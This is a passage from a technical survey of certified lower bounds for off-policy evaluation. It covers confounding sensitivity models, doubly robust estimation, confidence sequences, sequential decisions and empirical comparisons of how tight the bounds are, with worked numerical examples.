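| 2.11 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 0.06 | 0.96 |

The case for deploying B holds only up to Γ = 1.25. That limit assumes B's logging probability stays between 0.082 and 0.122 whatever the hidden causes, which is a strong assumption about human decisions. At Γ = 2.11, the lowest value is far below the true 0.50 because the model allows for a hidden cause that predicts B's success perfectly, whereas the trait predicts it only partly.

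These figures do not yet account for sampling error. A simple way to get a finite-sample certificate is to give every record the highest logging probability that Γ allows. This can only shrink the weights, so the lower bound stays valid, as it does when London and Sandler truncate small logging probabilities. At Γ = 1.25, the weight of a B record falls from 10 to 8.2, and logarithmic smoothing gives a certificate of 0.444. At Γ = 2.11, the weight is 5.26 and the certificate is 0.278. Each certificate is valid if its Γ is large enough. The method does not use the limit on failures, so at Γ = 1.25 the certificate would approach 0.49 with unlimited data instead of 0.51.

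Kallus and Zhou prove a finite-sample guarantee for a whole class of policies under confounding. It bounds the learned policy's improvement over a baseline, with an allowance that shrinks like 1/√n but is inversely proportional to the smallest true logging probability. In the running example at Γ = 1.25, the allowance would be about 1.3, even without the term for the complexity of the policy class.

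Analysts can't determine the right Γ from the log. A common approach is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much the odds change. If omitting age changes them by a factor of up to 1.5, the analyst might assume that no hidden cause matters more than age, but the comparison provides no evidence for that assumption. In the job-training study, Jin, Xu and colleagues instead used the random offer of training, which gives its own limits on the effect of taking part. They chose the smallest factor at which the sensitivity model was at least as conservative as those limits for 80% of people. This factor was 2.5 under one of their two criteria and 4.5 under the other, both far above 1.25.

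### Sharp bounds and policy learning

Kallus and Zhou search for the worst set of weights within the limits that Γ allows, requiring the weights to average out correctly for each action over the whole log. The true weights must also average out correctly within every context. Because the search leaves out this requirement, the resulting bound is not sharp, meaning that a higher lower bound would be valid under the same assumptions.

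Suppose the cases in the example fall into two equal groups that the log records. B succeeds 90% of the time in one and 30% in the other, with a logging probability of 0.1 in both. At Γ = 1.25, the overall requirement alone still gives 0.51. Applying the earlier formula to each group separately gives 0.878 and 0.246, which average 0.56. The first figure is lower because the overall requirement allows hypothetical weights that make the less successful group look larger than it is.

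For continuous rewards, the sharp worst case has a closed form. Within each context and action, the lowest share 1/(1 + Γ) of the rewards gets the highest permitted weight and the rest get the lowest. Jin, Xu and colleagues use this formula to learn policies that maximise either the worst-case value or the worst-case improvement over a default. These two criteria can select different policies. At Γ = 1.3 in the running example, the value of "always B" is at least 0.492, while that of "always A" lies between 0.488 and 0.512. Maximising the worst-case value selects B, because its worst case is slightly better. If A is the default, maximising the worst-case improvement keeps A, because B might be worse.

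Allowing for confounding can change who gets a treatment rather than simply reducing its use. In the job-training study, a standard method that ignores confounding recommended training for nearly everyone. As Γ grew, the robust policies recommended it mainly for people with more education but lower previous earnings. In data on the preschool programme Head Start, the standard method gave no child a place, while the robust method favoured children from poorer families whose mothers had less education.

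*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) extends the sharp bound to more than two treatments. On simulated data with weak confounding (a true factor of 2), the policy learned by this cautious method improved on random treatment by 1.12 points, less than the 1.31 from ordinary inverse propensity weighting. With stronger confounding (a factor of 4), it improved on random treatment by 1.00 points, compared with 0.71 for the best standard method.

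They also created confounding in a randomised stroke trial by dropping 60% of the untreated patients with high blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with low blood pressure, then deleting the blood pressure variable. This shifts the odds of a treatment by a factor of only about 2, but their method produced the best policy at Γ = 24. The Γ that produces the best policy is therefore a poor measure of how much confounding there is.

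The allowance in their theorem on the estimated bound includes neither the logging probabilities nor the errors of the fitted models, so it can be too small. Suppose a log of a million records contained only ten under B. With Γ near 1 and a single policy, the allowance would be 0.04, but the estimate's standard error would be about 0.15. Hess and colleagues call their guarantees asymptotic, and it is safer to read this theorem that way than as a certificate.

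### Other ways to handle hidden causes

The marginal sensitivity model can also bound an individual outcome instead of an average. Ek and colleagues compute a limit that the next case's loss will stay below with a chosen probability. They use part of the log to limit how large the new case's weight could be. They then weight the losses in the rest of the log, giving the lowest permitted weights to losses below a candidate limit and the highest to losses above it. The resulting limit is valid at every sample size if Γ is large enough. Varying the chosen probability produces a curve that describes the whole distribution of losses, including rare bad outcomes that an average would hide. Ek and colleagues recommend drawing the curve for several values of Γ. The probability covers the log and the next case together, so the curve does not provide a guaranteed bound on the average reward.

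Joshi and colleagues place no limit on confounding and instead use trial data to tighten the bounds. Without trial data, their lower bound counts only the rewards in the observational log, which gives 0.06 for "always B". A trial alone gives no useful lower bound for people with a particular combination of two relevant characteristics if it recorded only one of them. But in their worked example, where the true probability is 0.81, adding the trial to the log raises the lower bound from 0.405 to 0.765.

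Proxy-variable methods use recorded variables that reflect the hidden cause. Suppose the log contains a test that detects the trait correctly 80% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to the treatment and its outcome. The analyst looks for a score h for each test result whose average, given the trait, equals B's success rate:

0.8 h(positive) + 0.2 h(negative) = 0.7 for people with the trait

0.2 h(positive) + 0.8 h(negative) = 0.3 for people without it

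The solution is h(positive) = 0.833 and h(negative) = 0.167. Half of all people test positive, so the average score is 0.50, which is the true value of "always B". The function h is called a bridge function. In practice nobody knows the right-hand sides, so the analyst needs a second proxy to find h from the recorded data.

The proxies must carry enough information about the hidden cause, a requirement called completeness. If the test were right only 55% of the time, the scores would be 2.5 and −1.5, and small sampling errors would have large effects. If it were no better than a coin flip, the equations would have no solution. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* cites work on sequential decisions that used proxies to produce valid intervals for a policy's value, but only under structural assumptions of this kind.

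In *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection*, Sayah Varg, Ostadmohammadi and colleagues (2026) deliberately used an inadequate proxy in a simulation. They subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from each policy's estimate and chose the policy with the highest result. The chosen policy's average shortfall from the best candidate grew from 0.095 with 2,000 logged sequences to 0.180 with 128,000. Choosing the highest estimate without the penalty, from the same fitted models, gave no shortfall at the larger size. They call their penalised scores heuristic and don't claim that the result refutes the theory, whose assumptions the experiment violated.

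### Estimated logging probabilities

Even if the log contains every relevant variable, the logging probabilities may be unknown. Hospitals, for example, don't record the probability that a doctor would have chosen each treatment. The analyst then has to estimate these probabilities from the log, usually with a model that predicts the action from the context.

Underestimating an action's logging probability can inflate the lower bound. In the original example, there is no hidden trait and "always B" is truly worth 0.60. If the analyst uses 0.08 for B's logging probability instead of the correct 0.10, each B record gets a weight of 12.5, the estimated value is 0.75, and logarithmic smoothing gives a "bound" of 0.68, above the true value. With more data, both the estimated value and the bound would settle at 0.75. Using 0.12 for the logging probability would give an estimated value of 0.50,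 which is wrong but conservative.

A lower bound therefore needs a logging probability that is unlikely to be below the true value. With no contexts, the analyst can use an upper confidence limit. B's share of the 10,000 records is 0.10, and the upper limit at an error probability of 0.025 is about 0.106. With this limit, and the other 0.025 spent on logarithmic smoothing, the analyst gets a valid certificate of 0.505. Not knowing the logging probability has lowered the certificate from 0.543 to just below the target.

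A limit that holds in every context is much harder to find when there are many contexts. Ek and colleagues let Γ cover errors in the estimated probabilities as well as hidden causes. A Γ of 1.28 would have covered the mistake of using 0.08 instead of 0.10. As before, the analyst has to justify the choice of Γ.

### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimates described earlier reduce the damage from a wrong logging probability. With m for the reward model, each record gets the score

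Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) m(Xᵢ, a) + wᵢ ( Rᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Aᵢ) )

and the estimate is the average score. For "always B", let p be the true logging probability, p̂ the estimated one, r the true success rate and m the predicted one. The expected score is m + (p/p̂)(r − m), so the bias is

(m − r) × (1 − p/p̂)

The estimator is called doubly robust because its bias is zero if either the reward model or the propensity model is correct. With p̂ = 0.08 and a predicted reward of 0.50, it gives 0.625, while plain inverse propensity weighting gives 0.75. Plain weighting is equivalent to predicting zero reward everywhere, so its prediction error for B is as large as B's whole success rate.

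Doubly robust estimation protects against errors in the models, but not against a hidden cause. With the unrecorded trait from the start of this section, even perfect models of the recorded data would give p̂ = 0.10 and m = 0.60, so the doubly robust estimate would again be 0.60.

The analyst usually fits both models to the same log used for the estimate, so the models may memorise it. If the reward model reproduced every recorded reward, the correction terms would all be zero and could not reveal the model's errors elsewhere. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the log into, say, ten parts. The analyst fits the models on nine parts, uses them to score the tenth, and repeats this until every part has a score from models fitted without it. Unlike a single split, this uses every record in the final average.

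The bias is a product of the two errors, so it can shrink faster than either one. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of the sampling error. Many machine-learning methods can reach this rate under suitable conditions. Jin, Xu and colleagues prove that their doubly robust method has the same regret rate as if all the models were known, provided the models converge this fast and the logging probabilities stay above a fixed positive number.

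Such guarantees are usually asymptotic, meaning they show that the bias becomes negligible as the log grows but don't bound it for a particular log. In the example with p̂ = 0.08 and m = 0.50, the bias is 0.025, more than the standard error of 0.020. A nominal 95% lower bound based on the normal approximation would then exceed the true value about 35% of the time. The analyst can't compute the bias because it depends on the true r and p.

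Selecting the policy on the same log brings back the problem of ties for the best policy. Wei traces this problem to policies whose estimates respond differently to small changes in the data. His doubly robust method handles ties but loses some precision, and its guarantees are still asymptotic.

Finite-sample bounds for doubly robust estimates are possible if the logging probabilities are known. Jin, Ren and colleagues base their pessimistic bounds on such estimates, and say that known probabilities are typical of online experiments and logs from bandit algorithms. When the probabilities are unknown, they consider it essential that all of them have a positive lower bound, so that the estimation error can be controlled.

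The scores can be negative, so logarithmic smoothing and implicit exploration don't apply directly. Suppose a model fitted to an earlier log predicts 0.60 for B. With the correct weight of 10, a B success scores 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6, a B failure scores 0.6 − 10 × 0.6 = −5.4, and an A record scores 0.6. The average is still 0.60, but the variance falls from 5.64 to 2.4. The empirical Bernstein bound, which allows negative values, rises from 0.527 to 0.549.

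If the lowest possible score is known, the analyst can add a constant to make every score non-negative, then subtract it from the resulting bound. Here the constant is 5.4, and logarithmic smoothing with λ = 0.0175 gives a lower bound of 0.562, compared with 0.543 without the reward model. The shift is safe because absolute continuity holds and the logging probabilities are correct. But it also requires the logging probabilities to have a known positive minimum. Otherwise, a failure of a very rare action could have an arbitrarily negative score, and no constant would be large enough.

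## Do the guarantees hold for growing data and for decisions taken in sequence?

The bounds so far assume that the analyst computes them once, on a log whose size was fixed in advance. But real logs keep growing, and an analyst whose bound falls just short of the target will want to recompute it the next week. Suppose "always B" has a true value of 0.51, no better than the logging policy, and the log gains 1,000 records a week. An analyst who computes the normal-approximation bound every week for ten weeks, and deploys B the first time the bound exceeds 0.51, will deploy it about one time in six instead of one time in twenty. If the analyst keeps checking indefinitely, B is certain to be deployed, because an average eventually exceeds its expectation by any given number of standard errors. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality fails in the same way, but more slowly.

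Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, trace the problem to the sample size. An ordinary bound is valid for a size fixed beforehand, but here the size depends on the data, because the analyst collects more only after a disappointing result. One remedy is to plan ten checks of the bound and give each an error probability of δ/10. This lowers the bound as much as certifying ten candidates does. With the original log, the logarithmic smoothing bound for "always B" falls from 0.543 to 0.520, although logarithmic smoothing doesn't need this correction.

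### A bound for every sample size

A confidence sequence is a series of lower bounds, one for each number of records t, such that

P( V ≥ L_t for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

Let V be the policy's value and L_t the lower bound at time t. The ordinary guarantee is that, for every t, P(V ≥ L_t) ≥ 1 − δ. The time-uniform guarantee is that P(for every t, V ≥ L_t) ≥ 1 − δ. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that the two differ only in whether "for every t" is inside the probability. When it is inside, the analyst may stop collecting data at any time and for any reason, including that the bound has just passed the target.

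The proof of logarithmic smoothing used a product with one factor, (1 + λX)/(1 + λV), for each record. Let M_t be the product over the first t records. Given the earlier records, the next factor has an expectation of at most 1, so

E[ M_t | first t − 1 records ] ≤ M_{t−1}

A process with this property is a supermartingale, and it behaves like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or worse. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. No quitting rule makes such a game profitable on average, so a gambler who starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there.

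Markov's inequality gave the same limit for a single sample size. Ville's inequality gives the same formula with t in place of n, so the bound is a confidence sequence, provided λ is fixed beforehand and never changes. If B's successes arrive at a steady rate, the bound passes 0.51 after about 4,700 records, and the analyst can deploy B then. All the bounds hold simultaneously, so the analyst can also keep the highest bound so far, even if later records lower the current one.

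Resetting λ to 1/√t at every look would break the guarantee, because each λ has its own product. But a fixed λ keeps shrinking large values of X, however long the log becomes. With λ = 0.01, the bound for "always B" levels off at 0.573 instead of approaching 0.60.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a sequence without this ceiling. Its allowance is approximately √(2.13 ℓ S)/t, where S is the running sum of squared deviations of the X's and ℓ = 2 ln(ln S + 1) + ln(1.65/δ). The double logarithm widens the allowance to cover unlimited looks at the data. The table uses the full formula, including its smaller terms, from Molitor's *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026).

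| Records | Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.01 | Closed-form sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.273 | 0.204 |
| 10,000 | 0.543 | 0.490 |
| 100,000 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.573 | 0.589 |

### Logging policies that learn

Many systems adjust their policy as results come in, so the probability of choosing B for one visitor depends on what happened to earlier visitors. The records are then not independent, so the original proof, which multiplied separate expectations, no longer applies. The supermartingale argument still applies because it requires only that, given the past, the next X has an expectation of at most V. This is true if each weight uses the logging probability at the time of that decision.

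If a learning algorithm raises B's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 after 5,000 records, later B records have a weight of 2 instead of 10. At the same success rate, the certificate after 10,000 records is then 0.555, up from 0.543 under the unchanged policy. The analyst can also use a different λ for each record, provided they choose it before seeing that record. Raising λ to 0.03 for the last 5,000 records increases the certificate to 0.569.

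Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow any logging policy that depends only on the past and satisfies absolute continuity. Contexts and rewards may also drift over time, but not in response to the actions taken. If drift changes the value of the policy being evaluated, their confidence sequences for that case cover its average value so far, which may differ from its value after deployment.

### Watching a candidate before deploying it

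Karampatziakis and colleagues use a confidence sequence for what they call gated deployment. While the old policy stays in use, the analyst tracks the new policy's value minus the old one's by averaging (w − 1)R. The analyst deploys the new policy once the lower bound on this difference rises above zero, and discards it if the upper bound falls below zero.

Their sequence uses the gambling argument described earlier, except that the gambler bets on two facts at once, that the average weight is 1 and that the average of wR is v. Each record multiplies the gambler's wealth by

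1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wR − v)

The method requires a known maximum weight, because the bets may change from record to record but must never risk bankruptcy. It also assumes that the logging policy stays fixed. In 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records each, the error rate approached the permitted 5% from below. Without the bet on the weights, the method was more cautious than necessary.

In a test on a digit-recognition problem, the new policy was better by about 0.17, and gated deployment needed 657 records to establish that it was better at 99% confidence. An ordinary A/B test with a confidence sequence needed 440, but it gave half the decisions to a policy that might have been worse.

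Molitor extends monitoring to a list of m policies by giving each a two-sided confidence sequence with error probability δ/m. A policy drops out when its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy never drops out, whenever the analyst stops. If there is a unique best policy, ahead of the next by a small gap Δ, the time until it alone remains is of the order of

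( ln m + ln ln(1/Δ) ) / Δ²

This assumes that policy values don't change over time and that the variance of the weighted rewards doesn't keep growing. Positivity is enough to guarantee the second assumption.

In simulations, Molitor found the fixed sample size that would identify the best policy 90% of the time for an assumed gap. Monitoring required about 20% fewer records on average when the true gap was 25% larger than assumed, and about 60–80% fewer when it was two to three times larger.

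Molitor also re-analysed an adaptive experiment on misinformation, using 15,292 observations from social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the eight policies gave everyone the same intervention or none. The analysis eliminated video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 observations, and the control policy after about 13,000. A nudge to consider accuracy, a pledge and a set of tips from Facebook were still in contention at the end. The original study had favoured the nudge and the Facebook tips, but the data couldn't rule out the pledge.

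### Learning again after every batch

Often there is no list of candidate policies beforehand. A company learns a policy, deploys it, adds the new records to the log and learns again. Haddouche and Sakhi extend the PAC-Bayes bound to this cycle. They average M_t(θ) over the prior, as before, and the average is still a supermartingale because the prior is fixed. Ville's inequality then bounds this average after every batch, and the change of measure holds for every posterior Q. The resulting certificates hold for all posteriors after all batches, with a total error probability of δ.

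The certificate of 0.520 for "always B" under the two-rule prior would therefore be the same however often the analyst looked or relearned. The theorem requires a fixed λ and batches of equal size. Haddouche and Sakhi also prove that the learned policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, but they set λ to 1/√n to prove it. The rate therefore applies to a final log size planned in advance. They also assume that every policy in the class gives the best action at least some minimum probability.

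The second method does not require equal batches. It bounds the new policy's improvement over the average value of the policies that collected the data, so the target changes as the deployed policies improve.

Their experiments held the total number of records constant and varied the number of deployments, starting from a policy that chose actions at random. Because the rewards were noisy, even a perfect policy would have earned only 0.80. On handwritten digits, the final policy's measured value rose from 0.67 with one deployment to 0.78 with ten. On images from 100 classes, it rose from 0.20 with one deployment to 0.51 with 100, and the second method reached 0.56. A random policy rarely picks the right one of 100 actions, so better logging policies matter more on this task.

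### When one decision leads to another

A doctor who adjusts a dose every day makes a series of decisions, and each affects the patient's later condition. A policy's value is now the average total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. As in the mountain-car problem, every bound for a single decision still works if a whole trajectory of states, actions and rewards counts as one record, with the weight

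w = Π_t π(a_t | s_t) / π0(a_t | s_t)

These products grow exponentially. A ratio of 1.1 per step becomes about 13,800 after 100 steps, while a ratio of 1.01 becomes about 2.7. Long trajectories are therefore manageable only when the new policy stays very close to the old one.

Suppose each case in the running example requires two decisions and the new policy takes B both times. Only about 100 of 10,000 trajectories would match the policy, each with a weight of 100. If 60% of those succeeded, the best lower bound from the earlier table of rare actions would apply, which is 0.427. With three decisions, the bound would fall to 0.116.

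Jiang and Xie show how wasteful this can be, using a system with one state and two actions where the logging policy picks each action half the time. A log of 10,000 trajectories of 20 steps each contains about 100,000 examples of each action, which is plenty to estimate each action's reward. But a policy that always takes the first action matches fewer than one trajectory in a million, so the log probably contains no match and the inverse propensity estimate is zero. The chance of a match shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, which Jiang and Xie call the "curse of horizon".

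### Propose a policy, then test it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn a lower bound for trajectories into a complete learning procedure:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to predict the lower bound that each policy would get on the test set. Among the policies predicted to clear the target, propose the one with the highest estimated value. If there are none, propose the one with the highest predicted bound.
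3. Compute the proposed policy's lower bound on the test set. Return the policy if the bound clears the target, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Only one policy gets tested, so the probability of returning a policy below the target is at most δ. The search can still overfit the small training set and propose a policy that fails the test. To reduce this risk, one version considers only mixtures of the initial policy with a new one and chooses the mixing proportion by cross-validation.

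Thomas and colleagues compared a rigorous lower bound, the truncated empirical Bernstein bound, with two approximate ones from a t-test and a bootstrap. They call procedures that use the approximate bounds "semi-safe". In the mountain-car problem, the procedure using the Bernstein bound found an improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50 in some experiments.

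They also repeated the procedure, deploying each policy that passed the test to collect more trajectories. With 200 mountain-car trajectories and the approximate bounds, this raised the average return to between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for learning once from the same number of trajectories. The deployed policies collect data in more promising regions, which makes further improvements easier to certify.

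The guarantee applies separately to each round, so over k rounds the chance of at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ. The version used in the experiments kept old test data after a policy passed, although those data had influenced which policies came next. This made later tests more powerful but meant the proof no longer held after the first change of policy. The observed error rate was still below 0.6% in mountain car and zero in the other two problems, a small grid world and a simulation built from digital marketing data.

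### Value functions instead of products

The one-state example seems easy because every trajectory keeps returning to the same state, so each step provides reusable information. Methods based on value functions exploit this. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards, with each later step's reward discounted by a further factor γ below 1. This function satisfies the Bellman equation:

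Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the new policy's action there. The new policy's value is the average of Q over starting states and the policy's first actions.

Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, derive a lower bound by testing which functions are compatible with the log. For a candidate Q, each logged step i has an error

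e_i = r_i + γ Q(s′_i, a′) − Q(s_i, a_i), averaged over the new policy's choice of a′

The method averages e_i K_ij e_j over all pairs of steps, where e_i is the error at step i and the kernel K_ij measures how similar the situations at steps i and j are. Even the true Q has non-zero errors, because rewards and next states are random, but its errors at different steps tend to cancel in this average. A wrong Q tends to have errors of the same sign in similar situations, which makes the average positive. A small average of squared errors isn't the right criterion because squared errors can't cancel, even for the true Q.

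A concentration inequality gives a threshold that the true Q stays below with high probability. The lower bound is the lowest policy value among all functions below the threshold, minus a small allowance for sampling the starting states. The inequality has to hold only for the true Q, so there is no penalty for the number of functions considered. The method doesn't need logging probabilities. Its threshold grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, rather than exponentially.

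In exchange, Feng and colleagues make two assumptions that importance weighting does not need. The first is that the chosen class of functions contains the true Q. The class consists of functions up to a certain level of complexity, as measured by a second kernel. If the true Q is more complex, every function that passes the test may have too high a value, and the lower bound can be false. A larger class makes this assumption more likely to hold but lowers the bound. The second assumption is the Markov property, that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the reward and next state.

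For some other methods, the class must do more than contain the true Q. Jiang and Xie explain that the usual analysis of fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits Q to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, requires the class to contain the right-hand side computed from any of its members. Adding functions to a class can break this property.

### PAC-Bayes certificates for reinforcement learning

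Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, give a PAC-Bayes bound for trajectories. With T trajectories of H steps and per-step rewards of at most R_max, their lower bound on the average value under Q is the weighted estimate minus

√( R_max² (1 − γ^(2H)) τ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ) ) / ( T (1 − γ²) ) )

Q is again a distribution over policies, and τ measures how many steps it takes for the system's state to stop depending much on where it started. With γ = 0.99, long trajectories, T = 100, τ = 100, R_max = 1 and a KL divergence of 10, the allowance is 26, compared with a highest possible total reward of 100. The certificate applies to a policy drawn from Q and followed for a whole trajectory.

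The theorem is stated for data collected by another policy, but it assumes that the weighted rewards stay within the range of the unweighted ones. This excludes the large weights that make off-policy evaluation difficult. Clipping the weights at 1 would satisfy the assumption, but in the running example it would lower the estimate for "always B" from 0.60 to 0.06. The proof also appears to have a gap for off-policy data. It assumes that changing one step affects only the rewards from that step onwards, but changing even the last action can change the weight of the whole trajectory.

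In practice, Zitouni and colleagues certify policies using fresh trajectories rather than an old log. At each update, their algorithm collects trajectories with the mean of the current posterior and reweights them for other policies drawn from that posterior. Their certificates therefore show how reliable the measured performance is when the data come from nearly the same policy. On four simulated robot-control tasks, the lower bounds rose with performance during training, and the policies did about as well as those from a standard algorithm.

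Even these certificates depend on further approximations. The algorithm estimates τ from the data, and if that estimate is too low, the bound is too high. The algorithm also uses self-normalised weights. The paper treats these as conservative, but normalising, unlike clipping, can raise the estimate of the policy's value.

### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the set of trajectories used to train a policy. A trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. Haroon and Fleming train a model on comparisons of short clips to score how safe trajectories are, then keep only those that score above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they label 200 randomly drawn trajectories as safe or unsafe and test a fixed series of thresholds, starting with the strictest. The method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which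 more than 25% of trajectories are unsafe. If no threshold passes, it returns a cautious selection without certifying it.

A policy then learns to imitate the selected trajectories. Haroon and Fleming state that the certificate covers only the training set; they measure the policy's cost but do not certify it. The method certified its selection on four of fifteen simulated tasks, and the resulting policies stayed within budget on all four. On the Swimmer task, where the method did not certify its selection, the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained only on trajectories known to be safe exceeded the budget on Swimmer, with an average cost of 37.

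## How tight are the bounds in practice, and do they pick better policies?

A valid bound can be too low to be useful, though even a very low bound can rank policies correctly. Experiments therefore have to measure separately how often a bound exceeds the true value, how far below that value it usually lies, and whether choosing by the bound gives better policies than choosing by an estimate. All three measurements require the true value of each policy, which a real log doesn't contain.

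### Logs made from labelled data

Most researchers solve this by making a log from a classification data set, in which each case has features and one correct label. The features become the context, the labels become the actions, and choosing the correct label earns a reward of 1. A computer draws one action for each case from a logging policy the researchers designed, and records only that action's reward. The researchers still have all the labels, so they can calculate what any other policy would have earned.

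Kuzborskij and colleagues used an "ideal" policy that is e^(1/τ) times as likely to pick the correct label as each wrong one, where the temperature τ controls how random the policy is. With five labels and τ = 0.2, it picks the correct label 97.4% of the time. The logging policy is the same except on two "faulty" labels, where it favours a particular wrong answer and picks the correct label only 0.66% of the time. When it does pick the correct label in those cases, the record has a weight of 148 under the ideal policy. If the labels are equally common, a log of 5,000 records contains about 13 such records, which supply two-fifths of the ideal policy's estimated value.

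These tests are demanding because a few records have very large weights, but they are otherwise easy. The logging probabilities are known exactly and are never zero. No hidden cause affects both the action and the reward, and the test cases come from the same data set as the log. The results therefore don't show how a bound performs when staff override the system, when an analyst has to estimate the logging probabilities, or when the population changes after deployment.

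### How often the bounds fail

Kuzborskij and colleagues checked four lower bounds on 100 simulated logs of 10,000 records for each error probability δ. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², was about 655. This is roughly the number of records drawn directly from the new policy that would be equally informative. (For "always B" in the running example it is 1,000, the number of B records.)

None of the four bounds exceeded the true value in any of the 100 logs, whatever the value of δ. If a bound failed 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 logs would be 0.6%, so the bounds at δ = 0.05 were almost certainly more conservative than necessary.

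A guarantee that covers every distribution of rewards has to be somewhat conservative. If "always B" has a true value of 0.60, its logarithmic smoothing bound exceeds 0.60 in about 0.7% of logs, and its empirical Bernstein bound does so in fewer than 0.1%. But a guarantee can be only slightly conservative. The error rate of the confidence sequence for gated deployment came close to the permitted 5%.

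Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro found in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* that their empirical likelihood interval improved on earlier ones in finite samples. In tests by Kuzborskij and colleagues, however, its lower bound exceeded the policy's true value too often when δ was small.

### How far below the truth they lie

The ideal policy in the five-label problem has a true value of 0.974. The components that Kuzborskij and colleagues report for their bound imply lower bounds of about 0.26 with 5,000 records, 0.45 with 10,000 and 0.61 with 20,000, which still leaves more than a third of the policy's value uncertified. These figures use δ = 0.01, shared among three candidates.

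Sakhi and colleagues compared several bounds on the kropt data set, which has 18 labels. They added noise so that the correct label earned a reward 80% of the time and any other label 20% of the time. The table gives the relative width of each bound, which is its distance from the true value as a fraction of that value. A width of 1 means the certificate is zero.

| Bound | 256 records | 4,096 records | 16,384 records |
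|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.362 | 0.117 | 0.035 |
| Implicit exploration | 0.373 | 0.126 | 0.041 |
| Empirical Bernstein, clipped weights | 0.917 | 0.327 | 0.138 |
| Kuzborskij and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.472 | 0.257 |

The policy being evaluated is worth about 0.80, and its lower bound from logarithmic smoothing rises from 0.51 with 256 records to 0.77 with 16,384. The last row is not a fair test of the bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues, because their corrected proof requires exactly one rewarded action in each context, and the added noise violates that condition.

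The widths of the bounds depend heavily on the data set and the policy. Sakhi and colleagues repeated the comparison in about 500 scenarios on 11 data sets. The average width for logarithmic smoothing was 0.060 on the largest data set, kropt, but 0.573 on the smallest, which had 336 cases. A typical lower bound on the smallest data set was less than half the policy's true value.

At matching settings, the lower bound from logarithmic smoothing is provably at least as high as the one from implicit exploration, and the experiments show by how much they differ. The difference was small for the most deterministic target policies, where the average widths were 0.308 for logarithmic smoothing and 0.332 for implicit exploration. For the most random policies, the widths were 0.323 and 0.432.

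### Choosing from a short list

Kuzborskij and colleagues also tested whether their bound picks good policies. The candidates were the ideal policy and two policies fitted to logged data, one by maximising the inverse propensity estimate and the other the self-normalised estimate. Each method chose the candidate it scored highest. The table gives the chosen policy's average reward on separate test cases over ten trials.

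| Score used for choosing | 5,000 records | 10,000 records | 20,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their bound | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bound with a constant added to logging probabilities | 0.710 | 0.837 | 0.900 |
| The same with a reward model | No choice | 0.837 | 0.941 |
| Chebyshev bound | No choice | No choice | No choice |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.883 |

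"No choice" means the bound was vacuous for every candidate. The rewards of 1.000 are above the ideal policy's 0.974, so the test probably scored each policy's most likely action instead of a random draw from the policy. Seven perfect choices and three nearly worthless ones would produce the average of 0.710 and its standard deviation of 0.443.

Choosing a policy by a bound did not always beat choosing one by an estimate. The doubly robust estimate did better than the bound in the second row at all three sizes, although ten trials are too few to measure such differences precisely.

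That bound was also lower than it had to be. It adds a constant to the logging probabilities, then subtracts an allowance for the resulting bias. The allowance was 0.293 for the ideal policy at 5,000 records. A lower bound doesn't need it, because adding the constant shrinks the weights, which can only lower the expected estimate, as truncation does. With the allowance, the average certificate was about 0.03 for the ideal policy and 0.10 for one of the fitted policies, so the bound ranked the two in the wrong order. Without it, the certificates would have been about 0.32 and 0.31, putting the ideal policy barely ahead. Its certificate would also have been higher than the 0.26 from the bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues.

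On eight real data sets, policies chosen with Kuzborskij and colleagues' bound had average rewards of 0.90 to 0.91. Policies chosen with the bound in the second row matched this on five of the data sets but fell to between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other three. With the doubly robust estimate, average rewards ranged from 0.21 to 0.91. The Chebyshev bound was vacuous on seven of the eight data sets. On two data sets every bound was vacuous at δ = 0.01, so Kuzborskij and colleagues raised δ to 0.05 there.

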